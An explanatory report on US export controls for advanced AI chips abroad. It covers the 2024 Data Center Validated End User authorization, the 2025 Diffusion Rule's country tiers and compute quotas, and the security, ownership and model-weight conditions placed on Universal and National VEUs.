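# The Biden administration's export rules for AI data centers abroad: Validated End-User authorizations and the Diffusion Rule's country tiers

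## The chip controls and the September 2024 authorization for data centers

In September 2024 and January 2025, the Biden administration issued two rules on who outside the United States could receive large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Both came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The first created the Data Center Validated End User authorization (Data Center VEU), which let a foreign data center receive chips without a separate license for each shipment once the US government had vetted the operator. The second, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 13, 2025, is usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a license for the chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most countries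 could receive. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would drop it. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Export licenses and the measure of a chip

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. BIS lists these items on the Commerce Control List. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) explains that whether a listed item needs a license depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what, so the same semiconductor may need a license for one country but not for another. US controls still apply after the item leaves the country. Moving a chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or handing it to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer) can also require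 a license.

*Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, which covers applications, allows only a person in the United States to apply for a license to export from the United States. A data center operator in Riyadh that wants chips from an American warehouse therefore depends on its supplier to apply for a license, and to apply again when a later order falls outside that license.

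BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. BIS multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score much by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the results differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest one.

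The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800 for chips designed or marketed for data centers. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a facility and set a threshold for the total. The November 2026 rule, for example, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centers that give remote access to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that total.

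### From China to the Gulf

BIS first imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 to keep China, and other countries that Washington regarded as a concern, from using American chips for military AI, mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to more countries.

From October 2023, exporters needed a license to send the chips to any country in BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Group D:1 holds countries under national security controls, D:4 those under missile technology controls, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. D:5 had 23 members in October 2024, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The license requirement also covered Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam, none of which was under a US arms embargo.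 According to King & Spalding, part of the concern was transshipment, in which buyers in countries with looser controls purchase American technology and pass it on to China or Russia.

A Chinese company could in principle have avoided the country-group restrictions by setting up somewhere outside those groups. To prevent this, BIS at the same time required a license anywhere in the world for specified end uses on behalf of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, as it recounted in the Federal Register (2024).

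Companies building large data centers in the Gulf could get licenses, but they had to apply for each one and wait. In the case of Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati AI firm G42, American officials worried that China might gain access to the technology, and the exports were delayed. Washington eventually approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, on condition that Microsoft keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries, according to Inc. Arabia's *US Approves AI Chip Export for Microsoft-G42 UAE Partnership*, which relied on an Axios report citing two anonymous sources.

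### The older program for China and India

BIS already had a program to avoid repeated licensing. A validated end user (VEU) is a named company that the US government has vetted in advance, so that any supplier can ship it listed items under one general authorization. Until 2024 the program covered only China and India. An authorization had no expiry date, but BIS regularly reviewed holders and could inspect them on site, as it explained in the Federal Register (2011).

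Most holders of Validated End-User authorizations had little to do with AI data centers. They included the Chinese memory-chip factories of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin and a General Electric research site in Bangalore. In 2024, BIS applied the program's basic arrangement to data centers, in which a company accepts heavy scrutiny once and its suppliers then no longer have to apply for licenses.

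### What the September 2024 rule offered

BIS announced the Data Center VEU on September 30, 2024, and put it into effect two days later. It issued a final rule without asking for public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. BIS renamed the existing program the "General VEU" and kept it alongside the new authorization, which had its own conditions.

A data center could qualify in any country where the advanced chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. This opened the program to the Gulf states, which the older program had not covered, but excluded China, where nearly all the General VEUs were located.

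The data center authorization covered every item on the Commerce Control List that a data center required and that needed a license for the destination, including chips, servers, software and technical know-how. BIS excluded items under missile technology or crime control restrictions and the "600 series", which consists largely of goods formerly on the US munitions list.

Holders could use the items only at their own facilities in an authorized destination. They could not reexport them without separate permission, and could move them within the country only to another of their own authorized sites. A General VEU had more freedom to move items within the country. The stricter rule makes sense given the worry about diversion, since a rack of AI chips is valuable to almost anyone and fairly easy to move by truck.

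### The application

The operator of the data center could apply itself, and so could an exporter or reexporter on its behalf. This was a real change from ordinary licensing, because the party with the most at stake no longer had to wait for a supplier to file. The first part of the application was common to both kinds of VEU:

- the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures
- the items it wanted, with their technical specifications and intended uses
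- the street address of every site
- a signed undertaking to follow the rules and admit American inspectors

The second part applied only to data centers and required much more detail. Applicants had to name their current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. They also had to describe any dealings with governments, militaries, or organizations on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements) or BIS's list of military end users. In its introduction to the rule, BIS also asked about ties to parties under Treasury and State Department sanctions, but the regulation's checklist omits these ties.

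Most of the other application requirements concerned security. Applicants had to explain how they guarded each site, which employees could reach the machines in person or over the network, how they logged and monitored activity, how they screened staff and how they would handle an incident. A cloud provider had to show how it verified its tenants. A "technology control plan" had to set out how much computing power each end use needed, which reviewers could compare with the size of the order.

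Finally, the applicant needed a plan to keep Chinese equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. This requirement covered the facility's other equipment as well as the American chips, and it may have been one of the more expensive ones for operators in countries where Chinese networking gear is common.

### Review by four departments and the host government

The application went to the End-User Review Committee, which the Department of Commerce chairs and which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the committee's procedures, a majority vote can remove a company but approval must be unanimous, so any one of the four departments could block a data center.

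The committee considered the applicant's record of complying with export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, its plans for future technology, and its ability to prevent both theft of the hardware and misuse of the computing power. The distinction between theft and misuse matters for AI chips because a customer who rents time on a chip over the internet gets most of the benefit of owning it without any hardware crossing a border.

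The committee also considered the host country's export controls and its adherence to the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate them. The program also involved government-to-government assurances, in which the host government made commitments to the United States on the safe and secure use of the chips. It is unclear how firm this requirement was. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that an interested company's national government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to give the assurances. The BIS press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the program "may include" them. The regulation itself does not list them among the factors the committee weighs. King & Spalding told clients that the host country must provide them, which was the safe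 reading. On that reading, a private company with an otherwise perfect application could be turned down because its government had not opened talks with Washington.

### Conditions, reports and inspections

A successful applicant received a letter listing the items it could obtain and the conditions it had to meet. BIS said it would fit the conditions to the risks of each case. It said an operator might, for example, have to bar people working for entities or countries of concern, admit US officials for inspections, or deny such customers computing power above "prohibited thresholds". BIS then added the company's name and location to a public list in the regulations, and shipments could begin.

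Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a written certification from the data center about its use of the items and its compliance with the rules. The exporter also had to tell the data center in writing which items were being shipped under the authorization.

By July 15 and January 15 each year, the data center had to report to BIS on the preceding six months. The reports covered its inventory of the items, when they had arrived and who had received them, who its customers were, and how it and those customers were using the computing power. Reexporters also had to report every six months, whereas those supplying a General VEU reported once a year. BIS could review the records on site and could change, suspend or revoke the authorization. The statements in the application were continuing representations, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, even while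 its request was pending.

On paper, this is much closer supervision than under the older program. But it depends heavily on what the operator chooses to report, and the operator can describe its customers only as accurately as it knows them. On-site reviews were the main check on this reporting, but BIS did not commit to any schedule of visits.

### No cap and no fixed standard

BIS set no numerical limit, per company or per country, on the chips Data Center VEUs could receive. It also put no number on the "prohibited thresholds" for customers of concern. The committee could write limits into an individual letter, but an investor planning a site could not look them up beforehand.

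BIS also did not set a specific security standard. The introduction to the rule called for a cybersecurity plan that complied with "relevant NIST standards", meaning those of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS did not say which standards were relevant, and the requirement in the regulation's checklist is simply for a "cybersecurity plan". The committee could therefore demand more of riskier sites, but applicants had to guess what would be enough.

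Each authorization covered one country. An operator planning data centers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed two authorizations, and presumably two sets of assurances. The Diffusion Rule later changed this for some companies by splitting the authorization into Universal and National kinds.

A refusal created no new license requirement for the applicant, and suppliers could still apply for licenses in the usual way. Suppliers won approval to send chips to the Gulf this way, as in the Microsoft case. G42 also won permission to buy Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Advanced Nvidia AI GPUs get UAE G42 green light from U.S. authorities*, which cited the news site Semafor.

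### Ten expected applications, no known approval

In the paperwork section at the end of the rule, BIS estimated that the change would lead to ten applications in total. It gave no reasoning for the number, but ten is a plausible order of magnitude for a program aimed at a handful of very large operators. The same passage estimates 29.4 minutes per submission, which is a standard figure for BIS's general filing system. Assembling the customer lists and security plans would have taken much longer.

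No data center is known to have won approval. The list that BIS printed with the rule in October 2024 contains eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all General VEUs. BIS removed three companies from the program in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). No report of a data center joining the list has surfaced since. This suggests that none has joined but does not prove it, because BIS would add one by amending a supplement to the regulations, and a small amendment can go unreported in the press. Requests that BIS refused or never decided would be even harder to trace, because the rule provides for publishing only approvals.

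The authorization outlasted the Biden administration. The table of contents in eCFR's *Title 15* shows that in July 2026 the federal code still contained the VEU section, the list of approved companies and a supplement of guidelines for data centers. But the original version had very little time to work. BIS said on the day of the announcement that it was already preparing further regulation on the subject, so a company thinking of applying in October 2024 had reason to wait for the new rules. They came three and a half months later, in the Diffusion Rule.

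## The three country tiers and how many chips each route allowed

Until January 2025, an American exporter could ship any number of H100s to Switzerland or Poland without a license. The Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Its exceptions and quotas would have determined how much this affected a particular buyer.

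BIS extended its chip controls worldwide partly because the country-by-country controls had gaps. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries those controls did not cover. It also wanted to see where large numbers of chips were going, who held them and what they were used for.

The requirement covered chips that met the 4,800 TPP threshold, chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high ratio of performance to chip area, and computers containing either kind. Less powerful chips such as Nvidia's H20 were not covered and did not count toward the country caps, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a critique of the rule by the research firm Rhodium Group.

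### Who was in each tier

Commentators supplied the labels Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, as in the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The word "tier" appears in neither the rule's preamble nor the provisions that set up the country groups. BIS instead wrote of destinations listed in "paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740".

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for inclusion. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country's companies had to work in an environment that encouraged them to use AI in ways that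 served shared security and foreign policy interests. The second criterion leaves a lot of room for judgment, and BIS did not publish an assessment of each country.

Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed group D:5 plus Macau. BIS kept its existing policy there, which was to presume denial whatever the quantity.

Tier 2 was everywhere else, about 150 countries according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). It included India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil, Switzerland and the Gulf states. It also included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria.

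### Headquarters as well as location

BIS continued to apply the headquarters test it had used since October 2023 to companies that were headquartered in a Tier 3 country or had an ultimate parent there. A Chinese cloud company that wanted H100s for a data center in Frankfurt faced the same presumption of denial as it would have for one in Shanghai.

The Diffusion Rule made ownership matter outside Tier 3 too. The Tier 1 license exception for chips required both the site and the owner to be in Tier 1. A Saudi company's German subsidiary could not use it because its parent was in Riyadh, and an American company could not use it for a data center in Riyadh because the site was outside Tier 1.

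The rule is less clear about how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat such a company's application for an ordinary license. BIS presumed approval, with no stated limit, for exports to a Tier 1 destination or to a company based in one. For exports to a Tier 2 destination or to a company based in one, it presumed approval only up to the country cap. An American company applying to send chips to its own site in Riyadh fits both descriptions. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's note to clients, puts such a company under the uncapped presumption. But BIS wrote in the questions and answers on its web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that any computing power it licensed for a company without VEU status would count against the host country's cap. So the American company's chips would probably have counted against Saudi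 Arabia's cap, but it is uncertain whether BIS would have refused the company once the cap was full.

### The routes and their limits

BIS set every quota in TPP. The table converts them to H100s by dividing by about 15,800. The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose the quotas in H100s and converted them to TPP. A newer chip with twice the TPP would use up a quota twice as fast.

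| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100s | Counted against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 license exception | Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 | None | No |
| Manufacturing exception | Private companies outside Tier 3 that develop, make or store the chips | None | No |
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer outside Tier 3 | About 1,700 a year per buyer | No |
| Individual license | Buyers in Tier 2 without VEU status | About 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | Yes |
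| National VEU | Vetted companies headquartered outside Tier 3 | From 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, per company and country | No |
| Universal VEU | Vetted companies headquartered in Tier 1 | A share of the company's own total | No |

Under the Tier 1 exception, a buyer gave its supplier a one-time written certification that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside Tier 1, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The supplier had to forward the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. For most companies in Tier 1, this was a small change from having no license requirement.

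The manufacturing exception protected supply chains. Without it, a server factory in Malaysia could have used up Malaysia's cap on machines meant for customers in Texas. Companies using the exception had to track the chips entering and leaving each facility and could not use the chips to train AI models.

### Small orders

The low-volume exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, which BIS described as well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Purchases by all subsidiaries of the same ultimate parent company counted toward one limit, so a group could not get a larger allowance by splitting its orders among them. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and obtain a certification that the buyer was still within its limit.

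BIS did not limit how many buyers in a country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated companies that each took the full allowance in one year would together receive about 51,000 H100s. That is more than the country's three-year cap, but none of those chips would count toward the cap. BIS also wanted advance notice of individual shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, possibly because a smuggler might have tried the same thing with shell companies.

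### The country cap

A Tier 2 buyer without VEU status needed a license to get more than the low-volume allowance. BIS presumed approval until the licensed chips in that country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward this total, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

BIS would review applications above the cap under a "policy of denial". ArentFox Schiff called this a presumption of denial, but the rule uses that phrase for Tier 3. If the two phrases differ in meaning, BIS's stated default was firmer for a Swiss buyer over the cap than for a Chinese buyer.

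BIS planned to publish a running total for each country. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap with a speculative application.

A Tier 2 government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty when the rule came out.

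### National VEUs: a rising limit

A company with National VEU status had its own allowance in each country for which BIS authorized it. The allowance rose on a fixed schedule:

| Period | TPP per company and country | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
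| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the cumulative total a company could have installed at that time. BIS based the schedule on its forecast of the clusters developers would need to train the largest AI models, and set the allowance about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that forecast.

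The schedule therefore depended on a three-year forecast of a fast-moving industry. National VEUs would catch up with the leading clusters if those clusters grew more slowly than BIS expected, and would fall further behind than BIS intended if they grew faster. BIS published the figures through 2027 in advance so that companies could plan, and said it would review the allocations for later years annually.

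Several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with the full allowance, so the country cap did not limit the total number of chips there. A Tier 2 country with two National VEUs at their 2027 limits and a full country cap could hold about 690,000 H100s, not counting small orders or data centers built by American cloud companies.

### Universal VEUs: shares of a company's own chips

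BIS limited Universal VEUs by percentage instead of quantity. A company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of that power there. The calculation covered advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

An American cloud company with Universal VEU status and 1,000,000 H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed sites in at least four countries to use the full amount. It could have put the other 250,000 in Tier 1 countries such as Japan or Germany.

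By 2027, a National VEU could have 320,000 H100s in one of those Tier 2 countries, more than four times as many as the American company. The American company would need nearly 4.6 million H100s worldwide for 7 percent of its total to reach 320,000. In the first half of 2025, the American company could have more chips in the country than a National VEU, which was limited to 60,000 or fewer.

The rule let a foreign company build more in one place than an American one because BIS had different worries about each. A big American company could meet the security conditions in many countries, and might then move much of its computing power to wherever electricity was cheapest. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think tank analysis broadly sympathetic to the rule, also says that cloud providers will go where power is cheap and governments offer financial incentives, and that those places may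 not be reliably aligned with Washington. Under the percentages, a company at its limits could expand in Tier 2 only by also expanding in Tier 1.

A National VEU from the Gulf or India had no large base of chips in the United States, so a cap based on a percentage of its total chips would have meant little. BIS instead limited the size of its installation and how soon it could grow. The high limit for 2027 also gave foreign companies a reason to accept American vetting, since they would otherwise have to compete for a share of their country's 50,000 chips.

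The Universal authorization had the practical advantage of covering every country outside Tier 3, while a National VEU had to obtain a separate authorization for each country. An American company that wanted more than 7 percent of its chips in one country could apply for National status there, because BIS excluded only companies based in Tier 3. The rule does not specify whether a company could avoid the Universal percentage limits by holding both kinds of status.

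### Controls on model weights

BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns during training that determine its output. Without this control, a company could have trained a model in Texas and sent it anywhere, which would have weakened the limits on chips. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training and can more easily remove its safeguards.

The control applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS chose computing power as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It reviewed license applications for companies headquartered outside Tier 1 with a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could use a license exception to store weights in their own country or, if they met security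 requirements, in Tier 2. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

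National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule aimed to keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS barred both kinds of VEU from training a controlled model outside Tier 1 without permission. A National VEU based in Tier 2 could therefore own 320,000 H100s but not use them to train such a model from scratch. It also could not normally store the model's weights at its own sites, because BIS allowed VEUs to store them in Tier 2 only at facilities that Tier 1 companies owned or operated. Customers abroad could still use controlled models over the internet.

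### One cap for India and Malta

The country cap allowed every Tier 2 country to license up to 50,000 H100s, regardless of its population or alliances. India, with about 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta, with about half a million. Poland, a NATO member, had the same cap as Vietnam.

The tiers also divided the European Union. Buyers in Portugal faced a cap that buyers in Spain did not. A Portuguese company could not easily avoid the cap by building in Spain, because the Tier 1 exception excluded companies with parents outside Tier 1. Rhodium Group objected that the tiers fractured the EU's internal market and that the caps and ratios defied market logic in some cases.

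In the preamble, BIS called the caps "uniform default country allocations" and said they were meant to limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to qualify as VEUs. It also argued that Tier 2 buyers could still develop any model short of the frontier. These are reasons to have a cap and keep it low, but they don't explain why it should be the same for every Tier 2 country.

There is still a reasonable argument for a uniform cap. A given cluster of chips can train the same model in Malta as in India, so a large cluster is no less dangerous in a less populous country. A cap that rose with population or GDP would also have allowed the largest unvetted clusters in the largest countries, whether or not those countries were good at preventing smuggling. The caps also reflected the difficulty of enforcement, which CSIS treats as a practical limit on what Washington could do in Tier 2.

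A large market could support several National VEUs, each with an allowance that soon exceeded the whole country's cap, so the criticism about size is weaker than it first appears. In India, the uniform cap would mainly have limited buyers that needed more than 1,700 chips a year but did not want, or could not get, VEU status, perhaps including a government laboratory or a mid-sized cloud provider. Malta might never have reached the cap.

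The objection about alliances is harder to answer. Poland could double its cap by giving assurances that Washington accepted, but so could any other Tier 2 government. BIS published criteria for Tier 1 but no procedure for applying to join. An ally outside Tier 1 had no clear way to gain unrestricted access through a good record on export controls, and its companies would still have needed VEU status to build at scale.

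## How a company qualified as a Universal or National Validated End User

Under the Diffusion Rule, a company that wanted a very large data center in Tier 2 would usually have needed Validated End User status. No company is known to have obtained either the Universal or the National kind, so this account of the process relies mainly on the rule's text. For example, a large American cloud company and a company owned by investors in Abu Dhabi might each want to put tens of thousands of H100s in the United Arab Emirates. The first would apply for Universal status and the second for National status.

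### The owner of the chips applied

Several companies may share a large data center. For example, one may own the building, another guard it, another own the servers and another manage the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the owner of the chips to apply. According to BIS's published questions and answers, an owner that could not vouch for everything itself had to name the other companies involved and might have to get written assurances from them.

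Any other company that operated the chips needed its own authorization of the same kind. Only companies headquartered in Tier 1 could get Universal status, so an American company with that status could not use it for chips that an Emirati partner would run. The American company could rent the partner's building and have the partner guard it, if the partner signed a certification.

### The American company's application

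The American company would send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of the items it wanted, along with much of the security information that the 2024 rule had required. It would also certify that it would follow the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which BIS issued with the Diffusion Rule. The four-department End-User Review Committee would then consider the application. BIS said it would decide complete Universal applications within 30 days, but added the qualifier "as appropriate".

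BIS also promised that the original Universal approval would carry no requirements beyond those in Supplement No. 10, but it could add some later. The company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not previously told BIS about, and BIS could then require a license for the transfer or set extra conditions for entering the country. The company also had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a data center in a new location, which was a good reason to include every planned site in the first application.

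### The Emirati company's application

The Abu Dhabi company would go before the same committee and have to meet nearly the same conditions, but BIS could add others depending on the location and its risks. BIS made no 30-day commitment in its provisions on National applications. The company would also have to apply again for each additional country.

BIS asked National applicants for the same customer lists as in 2024. It also asked how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, and gave ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. A ping measures how long a signal takes to reach another computer and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the machine is far away, because network congestion can also cause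 it. The method works only while the machine is on and connected, and BIS would also need assurance that the right machine was answering.

The application also depended on relations between governments, though the rule is inconsistent about how much. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that assurances from the host country's government "may be sought". Supplement No. 10 is stricter, making companies from Tier 2 eligible for National status only if "their government" has an arrangement with the United States. Both passages refer to the same government when an Emirati company builds at home, but they may refer to different ones when it builds in Kenya. A careful applicant would have assumed that it needed the arrangement.

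If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the National authorization and could also stop a Universal VEU from operating in that country.

### The first shipment

BIS would add Universal and National Validated End Users to its public list of validated end users. Each company could list a corporate address instead of its data center's location, and could show suppliers its authorization letter while BIS updated the list.

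The supplier still had to obtain the written certification that the 2024 rule required. It then had to record the type of authorization in its electronic export filing, using code C76 for the American company and C77 for the Emirati one. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, announced the codes on January 29, nine days after President Biden left office. Companies could apply before the May 2025 compliance date because BIS put the authorizations into effect on publication, so that those able to move quickly could use them.

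### Owners and creditors in Tier 3

BIS wanted to prevent anyone in Tier 3 from influencing a company that held so many chips. It borrowed the test for foreign ownership, control or influence that applies to American defense contractors handling classified information. Under Supplement No. 10, reviewers would use the test to look for influence from Tier 3. They would examine the company's finances, its managers' and owners' links to Tier 3 governments, and any record of unauthorized technology transfers. The test also covered parent companies and subsidiaries.

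Both applicants had to report any stakes held by, and debts owed to, companies headquartered in Tier 3 or parties on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list. BIS exempted companies whose shares trade mainly on a Tier 1 exchange from reporting investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure is $1 million, so an American cloud company worth a trillion dollars would have had to report a Chinese state fund that held $5 million of its stock. The Emirati company could not have used the exception if its shares traded mainly in Abu Dhabi.

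The reporting duty suggests that BIS would have tolerated some Tier 3 investment. But Supplement No. 10 also requires "no" factors of Tier 3 influence, and it sets no maximum percentage for a stake. Applicants with Chinese shareholders would have had to find out from the committee whether those stakes were too large.

### Military ties, Chinese equipment and investments

A VEU could not have ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", two categories that BIS already used to restrict exports. Joint research counted as a tie, and the ban also covered employees acting in their professional capacity. A VEU had to tell the US government about any civilian joint ventures with Chinese companies, but these were not banned outright.

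The VEU also had to show that it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment made by companies headquartered in Tier 3, and on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, lists as security risks, which include Huawei's. BIS did not say whether a single Huawei switch counted as a dependency. Giving up Chinese AI chips would have been easy for a company about to receive Nvidia's, but replacing network equipment could have been expensive for an operator that had built its network around Huawei.

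Supplement No. 10 also required VEUs to follow American rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The American company already had to follow these rules, but the Emirati company, its parents and its subsidiaries would have had to follow them as if they were American, and report to BIS whatever an American investor would have to report to the Treasury. If its parent were a sovereign wealth fund, the condition would have covered the fund's own investments in Chinese technology. For some Gulf applicants, this could have been a bigger concession than any of the requirements inside the data center.

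### The building, the network and the model weights

BIS required a VEU's data centers to meet the security standards associated with the "High" level of FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services for federal agencies. They also had to meet nine further controls from the government catalogue that those standards draw on. Every year, a FedRAMP-accredited outside assessor had to attest that the data centers met these requirements. The assessor had to have already taken another cloud provider through certification at the High level.

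BIS also set physical requirements. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter intrusion detection system, with a 15-minute response time. It also had to meet parts of a Defense Department building standard and be able to detect equipment tampering. The VEU needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. BIS did not say who might try to seize them, but the host government is one possibility.

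Separate conditions protected the weights of the advanced closed models that the rule controlled. The VEU had to store these weights on devices it did not share with other organizations. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights. If someone could extract a full copy through a connection in six months or less, the VEU could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface there, such as one for sending questions to the model. For one terabyte of weights, the six-month threshold would be about 63 kilobytes per second.

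### Staff, shipments and disposal

BIS told VEUs to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center. It said VEUs should exclude anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. Former employees of other Tier 3 companies needed extra vetting. VEUs also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

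These conditions could have caused more trouble in the Gulf than in Virginia, because Tier 3 included Lebanon and Iraq as well as China and Russia, and many people from the region work in the Emirates. For example, a Lebanese engineer who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut would have needed an escort in the server room.

BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet three parts of Supplement No. 10: the FedRAMP and building standards (paragraph 14), the cybersecurity measures for AI (paragraph 15) and the staff rules (paragraph 18). Applicants only had to certify that they would comply by that date. A company approved in early 2025 could have received chips for most of a year before it had to meet the strictest security standards.

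The conditions on shipping and disposal applied without delay. The VEU had to agree on a security plan with the chip supplier, use vetted shippers, keep a record of who had custody of the chips and inspect them on arrival. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also had to dispose of retired chips in a way that others could verify, to keep the chips from reaching prohibited buyers.

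### Chip counts and revocation

Every February 1 and August 1, a VEU had to tell BIS how many advanced chips its whole corporate group had at each facility. BIS needed these counts to check the Universal percentages and the National quantities. Read literally, one clause covers the chips installed in Tier 1 but omits those in Tier 2, where BIS had most reason to count them. BIS probably did not intend the omission, because the next clause covers the group's total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3.

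Elsewhere in the rule, BIS kept the reports due on January 15 and July 15, which also covered inventory, so a VEU would have filed four reports a year with considerable overlap.

The VEU had to keep records for five years, cooperate with audits and tell BIS if it failed to meet any of the conditions. BIS could revoke the VEU's status in one country or worldwide, and could deny it future licenses. A serious violation in the Emirates could therefore have put the American company's expansion everywhere in Tier 2 at risk.

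### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The chip limits for National Validated End Users would not alone have stopped the Emirati company from training a controlled model. In the first quarter of 2025, it could have had 40,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would have performed 10^26 operations, the threshold for a controlled model, in about 73 days.

VEUs could not train controlled models outside Tier 1, even in part. Without permission, they also could not rent out computing power to train one for a customer headquartered outside Tier 1, wherever the chips were. For example, an American VEU would have needed permission to train such a model for an Indian developer, even on chips in Virginia.

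BIS allowed fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with further training, up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a VEU could use another 10^26 for fine-tuning, which was also the threshold for a controlled model.

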